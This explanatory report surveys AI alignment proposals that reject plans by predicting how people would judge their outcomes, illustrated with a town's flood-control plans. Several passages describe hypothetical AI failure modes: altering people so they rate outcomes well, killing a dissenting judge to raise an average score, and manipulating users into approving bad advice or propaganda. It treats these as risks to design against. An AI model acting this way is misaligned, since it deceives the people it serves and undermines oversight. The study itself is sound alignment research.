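# Rejecting AI plans by predicting how people would judge their outcomes

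## Judging a plan by the outcome it is expected to produce

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Much of the difficulty lies in telling the system what people want, and one family of proposals avoids writing this down in full. Before the AI carries out a plan, it predicts what the world would look like afterwards and how people would judge that world, and it drops the plan if too many of them would dislike it. The AI uses a model of human judgement, so people don't have to vote on each plan. In the main rival design, people (or a model of them) approve each action the AI proposes, before anyone knows its results.

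Judging a plan by its expected outcome is attractive because people are bad at listing what they want but can often tell when they have got something they don't want. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) illustrates the first point with a psychology experiment. Researchers asked men which of two photographs of women's faces they preferred, then sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Many of the men happily explained why they had preferred it. These men also failed to notice the swap, which counts slightly against the second point. In support of that point, Hibbard claims that people automatically assign a value to every situation they meet, without consulting a list. He compares the problem to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real usage did better than programs built on rules written by linguists. A townsman who would never have thought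 to add "and don't flood the neighbours" to his instructions may still object once he sees the neighbours flooded. Some people who favour other approaches also want humans to reject bad outcomes. A contributor to Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many pages on alignment, wanted humans to reject plans with huge side effects and the AI to learn from the rejections, while defending action approval.

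### The procedure in five steps

1. **Propose a plan.** A plan is a course of action the AI could carry out, in a description that exists before anyone acts on it.
2. **Predict its outcome.** The outcome, or end state, is the state of the world that follows from the plan, including effects nobody asked for. The part of the system that makes this forecast is the world model.
3. **Select a summary.** A full description of even one town after a flood would run to more than anyone could read, so the system picks a limited set of consequences to put to a judge.
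4. **Predict the spread of judgements.** A judgement model predicts how people would rate the summary. Its output is the share of a population that would give each possible rating, which holds more information than one average.
5. **Keep or reject the plan.** A rejection rule fixes which spreads of judgements cause the AI to drop the plan.

Any of these steps can fail while the others work. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) keeps prediction and evaluation apart because a system that does harm may have predicted the wrong outcome, or predicted the right one and chosen badly. The procedure described here can also fail between those two steps, when the predicted outcome is summarised. Even if the forecast is accurate and the judgement model predicts people's judgements correctly, a bad plan can pass because the summary left out the consequence people would have objected to.

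Parts of the five-step procedure already exist in software. *SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents that operate a computer. It predicts the future states an action might lead to, to catch risks that only show up later. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this general design in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. The guardrails they study compare the forecast with safety requirements, such as the policies that govern a task. These guardrails do not predict how a population would feel about the result, so they resemble the five-step procedure but do not fully implement it.

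### Notation

| Symbol | In words | In the flood example below |
|---|---|---|
| p | a plan | "raise the river wall" |
| o | an outcome that might follow from it | the town and its surroundings some years later |
| P(o given p) | the probability of outcome o if the AI carries out plan p | the chance that the wall holds in a severe flood |
| s(o) | the summary: the consequences of o that go to the judge | cost, houses flooded, yearly damage |
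| d(s) | the predicted share of people who would dislike what the summary describes | 0.2 if one person in five would |
| t | the threshold: the largest share of dislike that a plan may have and still survive | 0.5 if only a majority can sink a plan |

In the simplest case the world model puts forward a single outcome, and the rule reads: reject p if d(s(o)) is greater than t.

The number d is the predicted share of a population that would dislike the outcome. Suppose the rating scale runs from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and the judgement model predicts that 8% of the population would answer 1 and 12% would answer 2. If "dislike" means an answer of 1 or 2, then d = 0.20. Someone has to decide which answers count as dislike and which population's ratings to use.

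Most plans have several possible outcomes, so the rule needs a way to combine them. For example, a plan might have a 90% chance of an outcome that 20% of people would dislike and a 10% chance of one that 80% would dislike. (These figures, like all the values of d in this section, are invented for illustration.) The average share of people who would dislike the outcome, weighted by P(o given p), is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.26. This is below a threshold of t = 0.5, so the rule accepts the plan. A stricter rule might give more weight to unlikely bad outcomes by rejecting any plan with, say, more than a 5% chance of an outcome that most people would dislike. That rule would reject this plan.

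### A town that wants less flood damage

A town on a river asks an AI to halve its flood damage. If the AI did nothing, the river would keep flooding the low-lying district every few years. This is the baseline for comparing plans. The AI proposes three.

Plan A raises the river wall. An obvious summary would give the wall's height, the construction cost, the number of houses that stay dry and the fall in the town's yearly damage, but not where the water goes. ProPublica's *To See How Levees Increase Flooding, We Built Our Own* explains that a river confined between walls backs up behind the narrow stretch and rises on open land upstream. *Flood teleconnections from levees undermine disaster resilience* models a whole river network with many levees (raised banks or walls that hold back a river). The levees increase the area under water in a 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of happening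 in any given year, by a quarter of the area they protect. In some places they make the water up to 2 metres deeper.

People behind the wall can lose too. The Sny Island levee system on the Mississippi prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, according to UC Davis, but in models it raises floodwater in the town of Hannibal, Missouri, by up to 8 feet. Up to a third of the homes behind the levee also face a higher risk of flood damage than they would without it, because levee failures are catastrophic. A wall can also draw new building onto the land behind it. *Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation* (2025) notes that many studies find this growth outweighs the protection, though the size of the effect depends heavily on how households behave. So even if "yearly damage falls by half" is true in the year the town finishes the wall, it could be false twenty years later.

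**Plan B diverts water onto farmland downstream.** The obvious summary lists how far the river's peak level drops at the town, how much farmland floods, how often it floods and what compensation the farmers receive. China uses riverside land this way as a major part of its flood control. Some of the areas it now floods had never been used for this before and have filled up with farms and even homes. Reuters' *China expands compensation for flood-hit communities* (2025) reports that this has caused social tensions. China's revised rules promise direct compensation from the central government and payments for lost livestock.

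The Metro Flood Diversion Authority's *Land Management Frequently Asked Questions* describes a less obvious loss. The page is for landowners in North Dakota and Minnesota whose property lies in the storage area of a diversion project. Their payment covers the right to store floodwater on the land occasionally and, where applicable, the loss of development rights. A summary that reads "these fields are under water for ten days in a wet year" describes the flooding correctly but omits the restriction on development, which also applies in dry years.

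Plan C empties the low-lying district. A summary of that outcome would give the number of households moved, the price, and the fact that no houses are left to flood, but it would leave out most of what residents talk about afterwards. *Divergent priorities in flood adaptation* (Niemann-Morris, Siders and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies and reports on voluntary buyouts in the United States, in which a government buys homes in flood-prone places and returns the land to open space. Reducing flood risk made up 62.6% of all recorded goals and 60.3% of the goals that residents stated. Yet when residents described outcomes, 49.5% of what they described was social or economic, and another 35.5% concerned the experience of the buyout itself. The recorded problems include long delays, offers below the value of the home, a shortage of affordable housing to move into, and the loss of a sense of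 community. These findings fit with the National Academies' *Community-Driven Relocation* (2024), which treats social ties and attachment to a place as strongly linked to well-being.

Residents asked for less flooding, but when they later described the result, they judged it largely on other things. This is about as close as the flood literature comes to the idea behind the procedure. The finding needs some care, because the review did not follow individual residents from one stage to the next, and a single researcher did all the coding. The review also shows how much the choice of population matters: 59.1% of the outcomes that residents described were negative, while 99.3% of those that the federal government described were positive. A judgement model trained on official reports would predict a very low d for plan C.

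### Rating an action, an outcome or a description

"Would people approve of plan C?" is an ambiguous question, and the answers to its different readings can come apart.

In action approval, a person rates the action itself before anyone knows the results, for example by saying whether the town should move these families out of their homes. The rating can still take consequences into account. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner described a training method in which one reward mostly evaluates outcomes, while a separate approval reward evaluates the long-term impact of an intermediate action. But a person who considers consequences when approving an action has to forecast them, perhaps with help, whereas in the five-step procedure the world model makes the forecast and the person only has to say how good or bad the result is.

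People can also find an action repellent regardless of its results. Cushman (2013) proposed that moral judgement draws on two ways of assigning value. One attaches value directly to actions, based on past experience, and the other uses a causal model to evaluate an action by its expected consequences. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, built a scale that separately measures aversion to seeing others suffer a painful outcome and aversion to performing the act oneself. In the flood example, someone might recoil from sending officials to clear a street but still rate the outcome as good when shown the families settled and safe five years later. Someone else might see nothing wrong with opening a floodgate onto empty fields but be appalled by what it did to the farms.

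Rating the outcome itself would mean rating the whole state of the world. People come closest by living in it, as the buyout residents did, and even they each saw only a small part. Hibbard's design tries to approximate this in simulation. His AI runs its model of the world forward and asks a modelled person in that predicted future to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1, without giving them a summary of the outcome. The design requires a world model detailed enough to contain people who can answer questions.

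The five-step procedure rates only a description of the outcome. The share of dislike is written d(s) rather than d(o) because the judgement model receives only the summary, so how well the rating reflects the outcome depends on what the summary includes. Suppose the summary of plan C lists the cost, the number of households and the end of flooding in the district, and the judgement model predicts d = 0.30. Add two facts from the same outcome, that a third of the families found no home they could afford in the town and that the district's school closed, and the prediction rises to 0.60. With t = 0.5, the plan passes on the shorter summary and is rejected on the longer one, although the plan, its outcome and the townspeople's values are unchanged. In later sections, an outcome judgement means a rating that somebody gives, or that a model predicts somebody would give, to an end state after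 a description or some other display of it.

### Rejecting plans and picking the best one

The same predicted judgements can be used in two different ways. Suppose that, with the longer summaries, d is 0.35 for plan A, 0.26 for plan B and 0.60 for plan C, and t is again 0.5.

A system that only rejects plans drops plan C. Plans A and B both pass, and B's larger margin has no effect, so something else has to choose between them, such as the town council, the budget or a coin toss. A system that maximises chooses plan B because people would dislike it least, and would switch to a plan D at 0.25. Hibbard's agent maximises in this way. It uses the ratings it predicts and the probabilities of what would follow to compute an expected value for every available action, then takes the action with the highest value.

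The two systems also behave differently when every plan is bad. If all three plans scored above 0.5, the maximiser would still return the least disliked one, while the rejecting system would return nothing and leave the town with its baseline, the floods it already has. Whether returning nothing is safer depends on how bad that baseline is.

Rejecting a plan only matters if the AI cannot go ahead with it anyway. Zhao and colleagues compared guardrails that show the forecast to the AI, which may then change its action or proceed, with guardrails that check each eligible action and block those whose forecast looks unsafe. In their tests on digital office-style tasks, the blocking version improved adherence to the safety rules for all four AI models, while the advisory version made it slightly worse for two of them. On simulated household tasks, neither version helped consistently. The procedure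 in this report also blocks, since a plan with d above t does not go ahead. What happens after a rejection is a separate design choice. In Zhao and colleagues' blocking guardrails, the AI revises the action and submits it to be checked again, so even a system that only rejects ends up doing a small search for an action that passes.

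## Proposals to predict how people would judge an end state

Proposals for judging outcomes differ in who judges, what the judges see, when they judge, and what happens if they disapprove. Timing causes the most trouble because a plan can change the people who will later judge its outcome.

### The last judge

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. The AI would act where those wishes agree. His simplest example changes only what a person knows. Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, since Fred would ask for that box if he knew the facts.

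The judges are idealised versions of everyone alive, and the AI predicts their verdicts from models of real minds. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't follow. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying it. A procedure that only rejects plans relies on much the same asymmetry. Later in the essay, he made his rule optional because he worried that requiring so much agreement could make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

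The extrapolation might go wrong, so Yudkowsky considers a separate safeguard that he calls the Last Judge. Before the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. If the answer is no, the programmers shut the AI down. The judge is not allowed to ask for changes, because Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who could adjust the outcome would in effect be taking over the world.

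Even a plain veto gives people some control if they can use it repeatedly. Yudkowsky would let the programmers try about three designs, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Sixteen designs would give them 4 bits, but he says they should be extremely reluctant to try that many. He also says that vetoing a design before launch leaves humanity no worse off. That holds only if humanity's prospects don't worsen in the meantime, and elsewhere in the essay he expects careless developers to build something lethal if nobody builds something better first.

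Yudkowsky's more basic doubt about the Last Judge is whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil at interracial marriage, and some might then wonder whether abolition had been a good idea. He thinks something about even a very good future is guaranteed to horrify us. A judge who rejects whatever is horrifying would therefore reject good futures too. He leaves open whether the Last Judge is needed and says that setting one up safely would be difficult. Yet when a questioner worries that a majority might coerce a minority, he answers that the Last Judge, or whatever other check the theory requires, would have to approve first.

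In chapter 13 of his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom discusses a similar check called ratification, in which people preview the outcome an AI would bring about and can refuse it before it takes effect. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of an earlier chapter, presents a related idea, that an AI that carries out commands or pursues its own long-range objectives might describe what it will do before doing it. If the description covers only the AI's actions, the person reading it can approve those actions but would also need a forecast to ratify the outcome.

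### Hibbard's modelled voters

Hibbard replaces the single judge with a model of everybody. He starts from a chicken-and-egg problem: learning human values accurately takes a powerful AI, but a powerful AI that hasn't learned them is dangerous. His answer is to build two AIs in sequence. The first only observes. A large number of separate assistants, each talking to just one person, supply it with conversations to learn from, and none of them sees enough to build a model of society. From the whole record h, the observer picks the world model q that maximises

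P(h given q) × φ(q)

where φ(q) is the weight that q had before any observations. The second AI uses this model to choose actions.

In Hibbard's first version, the modelled people of the predicted future give the ratings. He points out that people are part of the environment, so the AI can raise its score by changing them. In the flood example, it might be easier for the AI to make the residents stop caring about their homes than to find them new ones. He admits that his 2001 proposal had the same flaw. It would have rewarded an AI for happiness that it recognised in people's faces, voices and body language, and such an AI might alter people so that they displayed more of it.

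His solution is to take the ratings from people as they are now. The AI runs two copies of the world model, one set in the present and one in the predicted future. A modelled resident of today's town steers a view around the future town, sees and hears a short stretch of life there, and rates it from 0 to 1. Altering the future residents no longer helps the AI, because they don't give the score.

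Here are the formulas in simplified form, using p for a plan and o for an outcome as before. (Hibbard's own versions range over complete histories of the model and its interactions.) The world model is probabilistic, so an interview with modelled person i could go in many ways. Let k stand for one way that ends in an answer within the time limit, and let w(k) be the answer. The person's rating of outcome o is the average answer, weighted by probability:

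r(i, o) = Σ P(k) w(k) ÷ Σ P(k)

The AI combines the ratings of all N people into one score for the outcome:

U(o) = (1 ÷ N) × Σ f(r(i, o))

The value of a plan is then the expected score of its outcomes:

V(p) = Σ P(o given p) × U(o)

In the full design the AI adds up such scores over time and discounts later ones.

The function f sets how much weight the unhappiest people get. If f leaves ratings unchanged, U is a plain average. Hibbard considers replacing the average with the lowest rating anyone gives, following the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst off. He rejects this partly because a single person who could never be pleased would then determine every outcome's score. He chooses an f that always increases but flattens at higher ratings, so raising a low rating adds more to U than raising a high one by the same amount.

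Suppose two residents behind the new flood wall each rate plan A at 0.9 and a farmer upstream rates it at 0.1, while all three rate plan B at 0.6. The plain average favours A, by 0.63 to 0.60. Applying a concave function to each rating before averaging, for example f(x) = x(3 − x) ÷ 2, gives 0.68 for A and 0.72 for B, so the AI picks B.

Other rules prevent other ways of cheating. The list of judges includes only people alive when the AI makes its calculation, so the AI gains nothing by creating people who are easily pleased. Anyone the model predicts will be dead at the time of the rating counts as 0. If the AI dropped the dead from the list instead, it could raise plan A's average from 0.63 to 0.90 by killing the farmer. Modelled parents or guardians answer for small children.

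Hibbard expects an AI that predicts accurately to avoid futures that a "significant majority" of humans dislike, but his formulas don't guarantee this. For example, an outcome that 60% of people rate at 0.4 and 40% rate at 1.0 scores higher than one that everyone rates at 0.55, both on the plain average and with the curve above. Yet most people put the higher-scoring outcome in the lower half of the scale. The design would need a separate rule to reject such outcomes based on the share of people who dislike them.

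Hibbard has the AI relearn people's values periodically, perhaps at every step, rather than fix them at launch, since few people today would want the world run on the prejudices of past centuries. This brings back part of the problem he had solved. The AI has no reason to change people's minds on purpose, because it judges each plan by their current values. But if a plan changes those values as a side effect, the AI will judge plans by the changed values after the next update.

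A second weakness is that the modelled people in the revised design no longer live in the future they rate, but tour it through a visualisation supplied by the AI whose plans they are judging. Hibbard concedes that this is less accurate than experience, but thinks it reasonable to expect that people in aggregate would give a low rating to a catastrophe they could see. A future designed to look good in the visualisation would be harder for them to judge correctly. Nobody could run the exact design because, according to Hibbard, its equations need more computing resources than this universe has. He suggests random sampling and simpler models of individual people as approximations.

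### Vetoes by modelled people

Some early designs from internet forums centred on a veto. In one, the AI draws up many plans for reaching a goal, ranks them by how well they would achieve it, and shows them to modelled people in that order. It carries out the first plan that nobody vetoes. If someone on the twentieth floor asks the AI to get them out of the building quickly, throwing them out of the window might rank first, but the modelled people would presumably veto it.

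One objection was that the voters need time to explore a future before they can judge it, and exploring it could change them, perhaps so gradually that they never notice. They would then say they like a result that they would have rejected at the start. The AI could cause this unintentionally, just by coming across a plan that happens to have this effect.

A defender replied that what matters is how many plans the AI goes through before it reaches a good one. We can put this as a formula. If each bad plan has an independent chance q of winning over the modelled people, and D bad plans rank above the first good one, the chance that at least one of them gets through is

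1 − (1 − q)^D

The defender proposed to shrink D by learning simple rules, such as "the models veto plans that involve human extinction", and discarding plans that break them before anyone votes. Simple rules can't be persuaded to accept a bad plan. The critic thought D would grow too fast for this to work on hard problems, and illustrated the point with made-up numbers. On an easy problem, three bad plans might take slightly fewer resources than the first good one. On a hard problem, there might be 1,000 such plans, of which the rules learned so far would catch only 300. If q is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one of the remaining 700 gets through is about 50%. If better rules cut the 700 to 70, the chance falls to about 7%. Neither side had evidence about the real values of q or D, and the defender said that measuring them would take extensive experiments.

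Another commenter feared that if the modelled people were detailed enough to be conscious, switching them off after each vote could mean killing trillions of people in normal operation. Yudkowsky, who also discusses a version of this worry, accepts that a ban on conscious simulations might limit how well an AI can predict individuals, or bias the predictions. But he thinks predictions about a whole population might still be possible. For example, an approximate model could predict with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposal. The five-step procedure needs this sort of prediction, which doesn't obviously require a simulated mind for each voter.

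Another forum design models both the future and present selves of each person. The AI asks each future self how satisfied they are with life, and averages the answers. The present self can veto any future self it doesn't recognise as a continuation of itself, which sets that person's score to zero. The veto is meant to stop the AI from turning people into cheerful creatures that barely think.

Slow change is a problem for this veto too, and the problem depends on which selves the AI compares. If each year's self only has to accept the next year's, many small steps can lead to a result the first self would have hated. If today's self has to accept the final result directly, the veto prevents this but may also block ordinary growth, since many twenty-year-olds would not recognise themselves at sixty. The two halves of the design can also conflict. Its proposer expected the system to stop a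 person from trying heroin because long-term satisfaction would drop, even though the present self wanted the drug.

In one later variant, the AI drafts a moral theory, explains to the public what would follow from acting on it, and gauges their actual reaction. It also predicts how a panel of especially virtuous people would react. If the combined approval passes a threshold, the AI may act for a limited period. Otherwise, it revises the theory and tries again. An obvious flaw is that the AI chooses the panel by applying the same moral theories that the panel is supposed to check.

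### Asking those affected afterwards

People who have lived through a plan's effects understand them best. A later suggestion on a forum was to have a language model (an AI trained to predict text) predict whether those people would want an event undone. Its author imagined testing this on stories, where the model would write a passage, ask every character whether to take it back, and do so if any of them said yes.

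The veto is simple, but it is far too strong for a town, where somebody would probably undo any flood plan and somebody else would undo the decision to do nothing. It can also be too weak, because the dead can't ask for anything and people whom the event has brainwashed may be glad it happened. People who have been brainwashed and people who come to value an unpleasant experience in hindsight both don't want to go back, and another contributor, who works on related ideas, pointed out that the AI would have to tell the two cases apart.

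A proposal on another forum uses people's judgment in hindsight as the standard for everything the AI does. Instead of training an AI to earn rewards, developers train a model to answer questions accurately, then ask it which action is best. The proposal's author argues that the model will predict which action people will later judge to have been best, because its training data come from human verdicts. The model's answer is an action, but unlike in action approval, the predicted verdict is one people would give after seeing the results.

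The problem is that a prediction can be self-fulfilling. Suppose action X is good for the user, and action Y is bad but would manipulate the user into believing that Y was right. If the AI picks Y, then the prediction that the user will judge Y to be best becomes accurate.

The author hopes to avoid this by using models that predict without trying to influence the world, and proposes a card test to find them. The tester asks whether the next card will be a heart. If the model answers yes, the tester puts down the queen of hearts, and if it answers no, a random card. A model that picks answers to make them come true should say yes. The author expects a pure predictor to say no, since only a quarter of the cards are hearts. But a pure predictor that predicts it will say yes should also predict a heart, and so say yes. A pure predictor could therefore give either answer, so the test can't reliably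 separate the two kinds of model.

A second safeguard is to train on examples in which the AI could succeed by cheating and the correct answer is to do the task properly. A new example would be used in training only if several earlier versions of the model, ideally with a human reviewer, agreed unanimously or nearly so. This may help when the versions make different mistakes, but a form of manipulation that all of them misjudged would still get through.

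### Two experiments with imagined consequences

None of the designs above came with an experiment, but two research teams have tested smaller versions of the idea. An AI that learns by trial and error may have to do something dangerous before anyone can tell it not to. In 2019 Reddy and colleagues introduced ReQueST, which instead learns what someone wants from their ratings of behaviour that hasn't happened. It first learns a model of how the environment works, then uses the model to generate sequences of behaviour for the user to rate. These include some that it predicts the user will rate very highly, some that it predicts they will rate very poorly, and some whose rating is uncertain or that are unlike anything it has shown before.

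The first kind, the AI's imagined best behaviour, is especially useful because it tends to reveal any mistake in the AI's idea of what the user wants, and the user can correct the mistake before the AI does anything real. Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing video game. The AI learned to recognise unsafe states without visiting them, and what it learned carried over to new starting conditions better than with earlier methods. The "users" in these tests were programs with known preferences, so the results support training an AI on ratings of imagined behaviour but don't show whether real people can judge a complicated future from a preview.

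Liang and colleagues came closer to that question in 2025 with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). They wanted to fix a problem with the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. A rater who has just read some advice has to guess how well it will turn out, and the advice can distort the guess. For example, a shopping assistant might get a high rating by letting a customer believe that a product has a feature it lacks. In RLHS, the rater sees a simulation of what happens next, such as the customer buying the product and finding out what it can do, before rating the advice.

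The team compared this with ordinary training in three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Training on immediate ratings produced systematically misleading advice, while training on ratings given after a simulated outcome served users' real interests substantially better, in the automated experiments and when people evaluated the results. The team also argued mathematically that the benefit can remain when the simulated outcomes come from the AI's own world model. I expect this depends on the world model's predictions staying reasonably accurate, since a simulator that learned to produce flattering outcomes would mislead the rater just as the advice did.

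Both methods use the ratings to train the AI. Neither predicts a population's verdicts or blocks a particular plan. The outcomes in RLHS were also small, such as whether a single customer got the right product.

### Whose judgement, and at what time

| Design | Whose values count | What the judge sees | Effect of a bad verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Judge | one living person's | a preview of the final outcome | shutdown |
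| Hibbard, final version | everyone's, as they are now | a tour of the future | a lower score |
| Forum veto on plans | modelled people's, possibly changed by exploring | the simulated future | the AI tries the next plan |
| Undo request | those affected, afterwards | their own experience | reversal |
| RLHS | the rater's, now | a simulated result | a change in training |

The arguments for using present judges are that a plan can't gain their approval by changing them, and that they have to live with the decision to go ahead. Yudkowsky's example of a visitor from 1800 is an argument against using them. A simpler problem is that they haven't experienced the outcome. Later judges, like the residents in the buyout studies, know first-hand what the plan did to them. But they may have adapted to a loss, or the AI may have persuaded them that it wasn't one, and a high rating doesn't show which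 happened.

Designers must also choose how much the judges know. The example of Fred's boxes is a good argument for informing them, since getting an empty box helps nobody, and RLHS found a benefit from showing raters even simulated results. The main argument for leaving people's judgements as they stand concerns who informs them. If an AI can override a person's "no" by predicting that they would say yes with better information, the person has lost their veto. Yudkowsky thinks that a human helper should accept a friend's refusal if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. He allows a powerful AI to go further, because he considers carrying out a fatal wish after a warning hardly better than murder. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who favours action approval, objects to asking anyone to judge whole futures at all.

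A design can combine present values with better information, as Hibbard's tour and RLHS do. A more cautious design could consult both present and future judges and reject a plan if either group would mostly dislike the outcome. Suppose 60% of today's residents would dislike the outcome of plan C after a full preview, but only 30% of the same people would dislike it ten years on. With a threshold of 0.5, the cautious rule rejects the plan. This protects the residents if the plan would have weakened their attachment to the district, but it deprives them of a better life if they would have come to see that moving was right.

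## Having people approve each action instead

Christiano's alternative is to have people judge the AI's next action rather than the future it leads to. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* presents his design through two characters: Hugh, the overseer whose ratings guide the AI, and Arthur, the AI. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If R(a) is the rating Hugh would give to action a, Arthur picks the a with the largest

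E[R(a)]

where E means the average over everything Arthur thinks Hugh might say.

Hugh doesn't have to rate each action himself. Arthur predicts how highly Hugh would rate the action, from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Hugh can therefore oversee many such AIs at once while doing something else.

### The weaker of the two sets the limit

Arthur takes only actions that look good to both itself and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of its decisions. If Arthur is the better chess player, it still plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, and passes over a winning move that Hugh would call a blunder. If Hugh is the better player, Arthur's poor predictions of his opinion limit how well it plays.

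Christiano suggests several ways to raise the limit. The imagined Hugh can think for longer than the real one could, with powerful computers and many assistants. He can rate very small decisions, such as which line of play Arthur should examine next, and the whole system may then play better than he does. An approval-directed AI can also help Hugh rate a more capable successor. Christiano also lists hindsight among the imagined Hugh's resources, which would make the design similar to the hindsight ratings in RLHS.

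The same limit is supposed to make the design safe. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Christiano expects Arthur to do half-hearted work, which people would soon notice, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the mistake. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* adds the case of an AI that is strongly instructed to switch off but calculates that staying on would serve its users better. It switches off if the users would rate that action more highly.

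### The bridge that might collapse

All of this depends on how Hugh rates actions, and one natural way of rating them is dangerous. Suppose Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it thinks Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold.

Crossing gets a 1 if the bridge is sound and a 0 if it isn't, while staying put gets the reverse. With a 99% chance that the bridge is sound, the expected rating is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying put, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. The ratings reflect which action is most likely to be best, but not how bad crossing would be if the bridge were unsound.

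Christiano offers two remedies and would probably use both. Hugh could rate actions by what Arthur knew when it acted, giving crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Or he could make the ratings reflect how much is at stake, with a very low rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for too much caution. For example, he might give 1 for crossing a sound bridge, 0 for crossing one that collapses and 0.995 for staying put in either case. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, which is now lower than the rating for staying put.

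Under the second remedy, Hugh bases his ratings on the value of the possible outcomes. The overseer therefore still needs some idea of how good or bad those outcomes would be, even though the design was meant to avoid judging them.

### Why Christiano would not ask about whole futures

People would have to evaluate an entire future to say how much they would like it "upon reflection", and that future might span billions of years and contain worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that this would take extreme reflection. People would probably have to learn more than humanity now knows, become radically different and wiser, and settle every open question about their values. Along the way they might stop caring about the real world, or convince themselves that they were living in a simulation. He thinks a few hours of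 ordinary thought are much less likely to change anyone that much.

He says the overseer can judge an action knowing only what the AI knows. Suppose the AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Finding out where the diamond is could take a long investigation, but the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the AI's evidence and time to think. If the evidence gives box A a 70% chance, the overseer should approve of choosing A, even if the diamond later turns up in B.

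Approving each action is also more practical, because developers can ask people, helped by AI assistants, to rate a sample of actions and then train a model on those ratings with existing methods. They can't collect ratings of long-term outcomes in the same way, because no one has finished reflecting on the next billion years.

The argument is strongest against proposals like Yudkowsky's, which depend on what people would want for the whole future. It is weaker against the five-step procedure, where the judge of a flood plan sees a short summary of one town some years later. "Only what the AI knows" could also become a great deal. An AI that has studied every flood record and every building in the valley may have reasons that no engineer could check in a week. Christiano treats it as a key open question whether AI assistants can help people understand everything an AI understands.

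### How much of the outcome problem comes back

Christiano tells Hugh, the overseer, to rate action a above action b if he expects a to have better consequences. To do this, Hugh has to carry out most of the five-step procedure in his head. An engineer who approves a higher flood wall without thinking about the land upstream misses the effect on the farms there, just as he would if he read a summary that left them out. Action approval doesn't protect against a side effect that neither the overseer nor the AI foresees.

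An approval-directed AI may also end up reasoning about outcomes. Some researchers objected that an AI could learn people's goals more easily than it could learn which actions they approve of, since there is far more data about goals. In Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano replies that an approval-directed AI can use the same data. It can watch what people do, infer which outcomes they want, and predict that they will approve of actions that lead to those outcomes. It would then need only a few ratings from people to confirm that they do approve of such actions. This AI would contain both a world model and a model of what people want, but it would treat the second model as an approximation and could depart from it wherever it predicted that people would object.

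A person's approval of an action can also depend on outcomes because they imagine where the action will lead. In an interview with Lindner for AXRP, Filan raised an objection along these lines from the researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and a person reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest. They picture a book that sells well and don't notice that it will be propaganda for AI. They approve the paragraph, so the AI is rewarded for the first step of a plan they would have hated.

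Filan concluded that this happens when an overseer foresees the attractive result of a plan but not how the AI will achieve it. An overseer who doesn't see where the plan is going has no reason to reward it, and one who sees both the result and the bad way of reaching it will refuse. Lindner agreed that the design would fail in Filan's case, but he thought the case was rare because people who can predict a result that well usually understand how the AI would reach it. He made an exception for prediction markets, where some traders may spot that a plan will score well and bet accordingly without telling anyone why.

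Judging outcomes can routinely put people in this dangerous position. A world model may forecast a plan's results far better than any person could, but a summary that lists only those results leaves out how the plan achieves them. In the flood example, residents might give a high rating to "no houses flood, at half the expected cost" without knowing that the saving came from threatening the owners. A summary could include the method, but then the people reading it would be approving actions as well as outcomes.

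Christiano admits that he can't draw a precise line between approving actions and judging outcomes. On Arbital, he imagines a machine choosing a chess move and lists preferences he might have about it: castling looks best to him, he doesn't want to lose the bishop, he wants to win the game, he wants people to respect his research team, and he wants a fulfilling life. Each preference concerns something further in the future than the one before. Approving actions uses preferences near the start of the list, and judging outcomes uses those near the end.

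### Would a rough idea of the overseer be enough?

Christiano argues that action approval is robust because an AI would need to understand little to avoid the worst mistakes. Even an AI with only the vaguest idea of human beings could guess that its user wouldn't approve of being killed. He compares the correct behaviour to a point in the middle of a massive crater of good-enough behaviour. An AI that lands anywhere in the crater will do things like ask the user what to do, and will gradually move towards the centre.

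According to a comment by Christiano on the same Arbital page, Yudkowsky objected that an AI that learned to predict people might settle on a general rule, such as "humans approve of whatever maximises expected utility". It would fill in that rule with its own slightly wrong version of human values. If killing the user ranked highest under those values, the AI would predict that the user approved.

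Christiano said that such a prediction would be plainly wrong and that people would find it comically bad. He thought the real question was whether it looks so obviously bad to us only because we are humans predicting other humans. But he still thought it would be easy for an AI to learn that people don't generally endorse actions that kill them.

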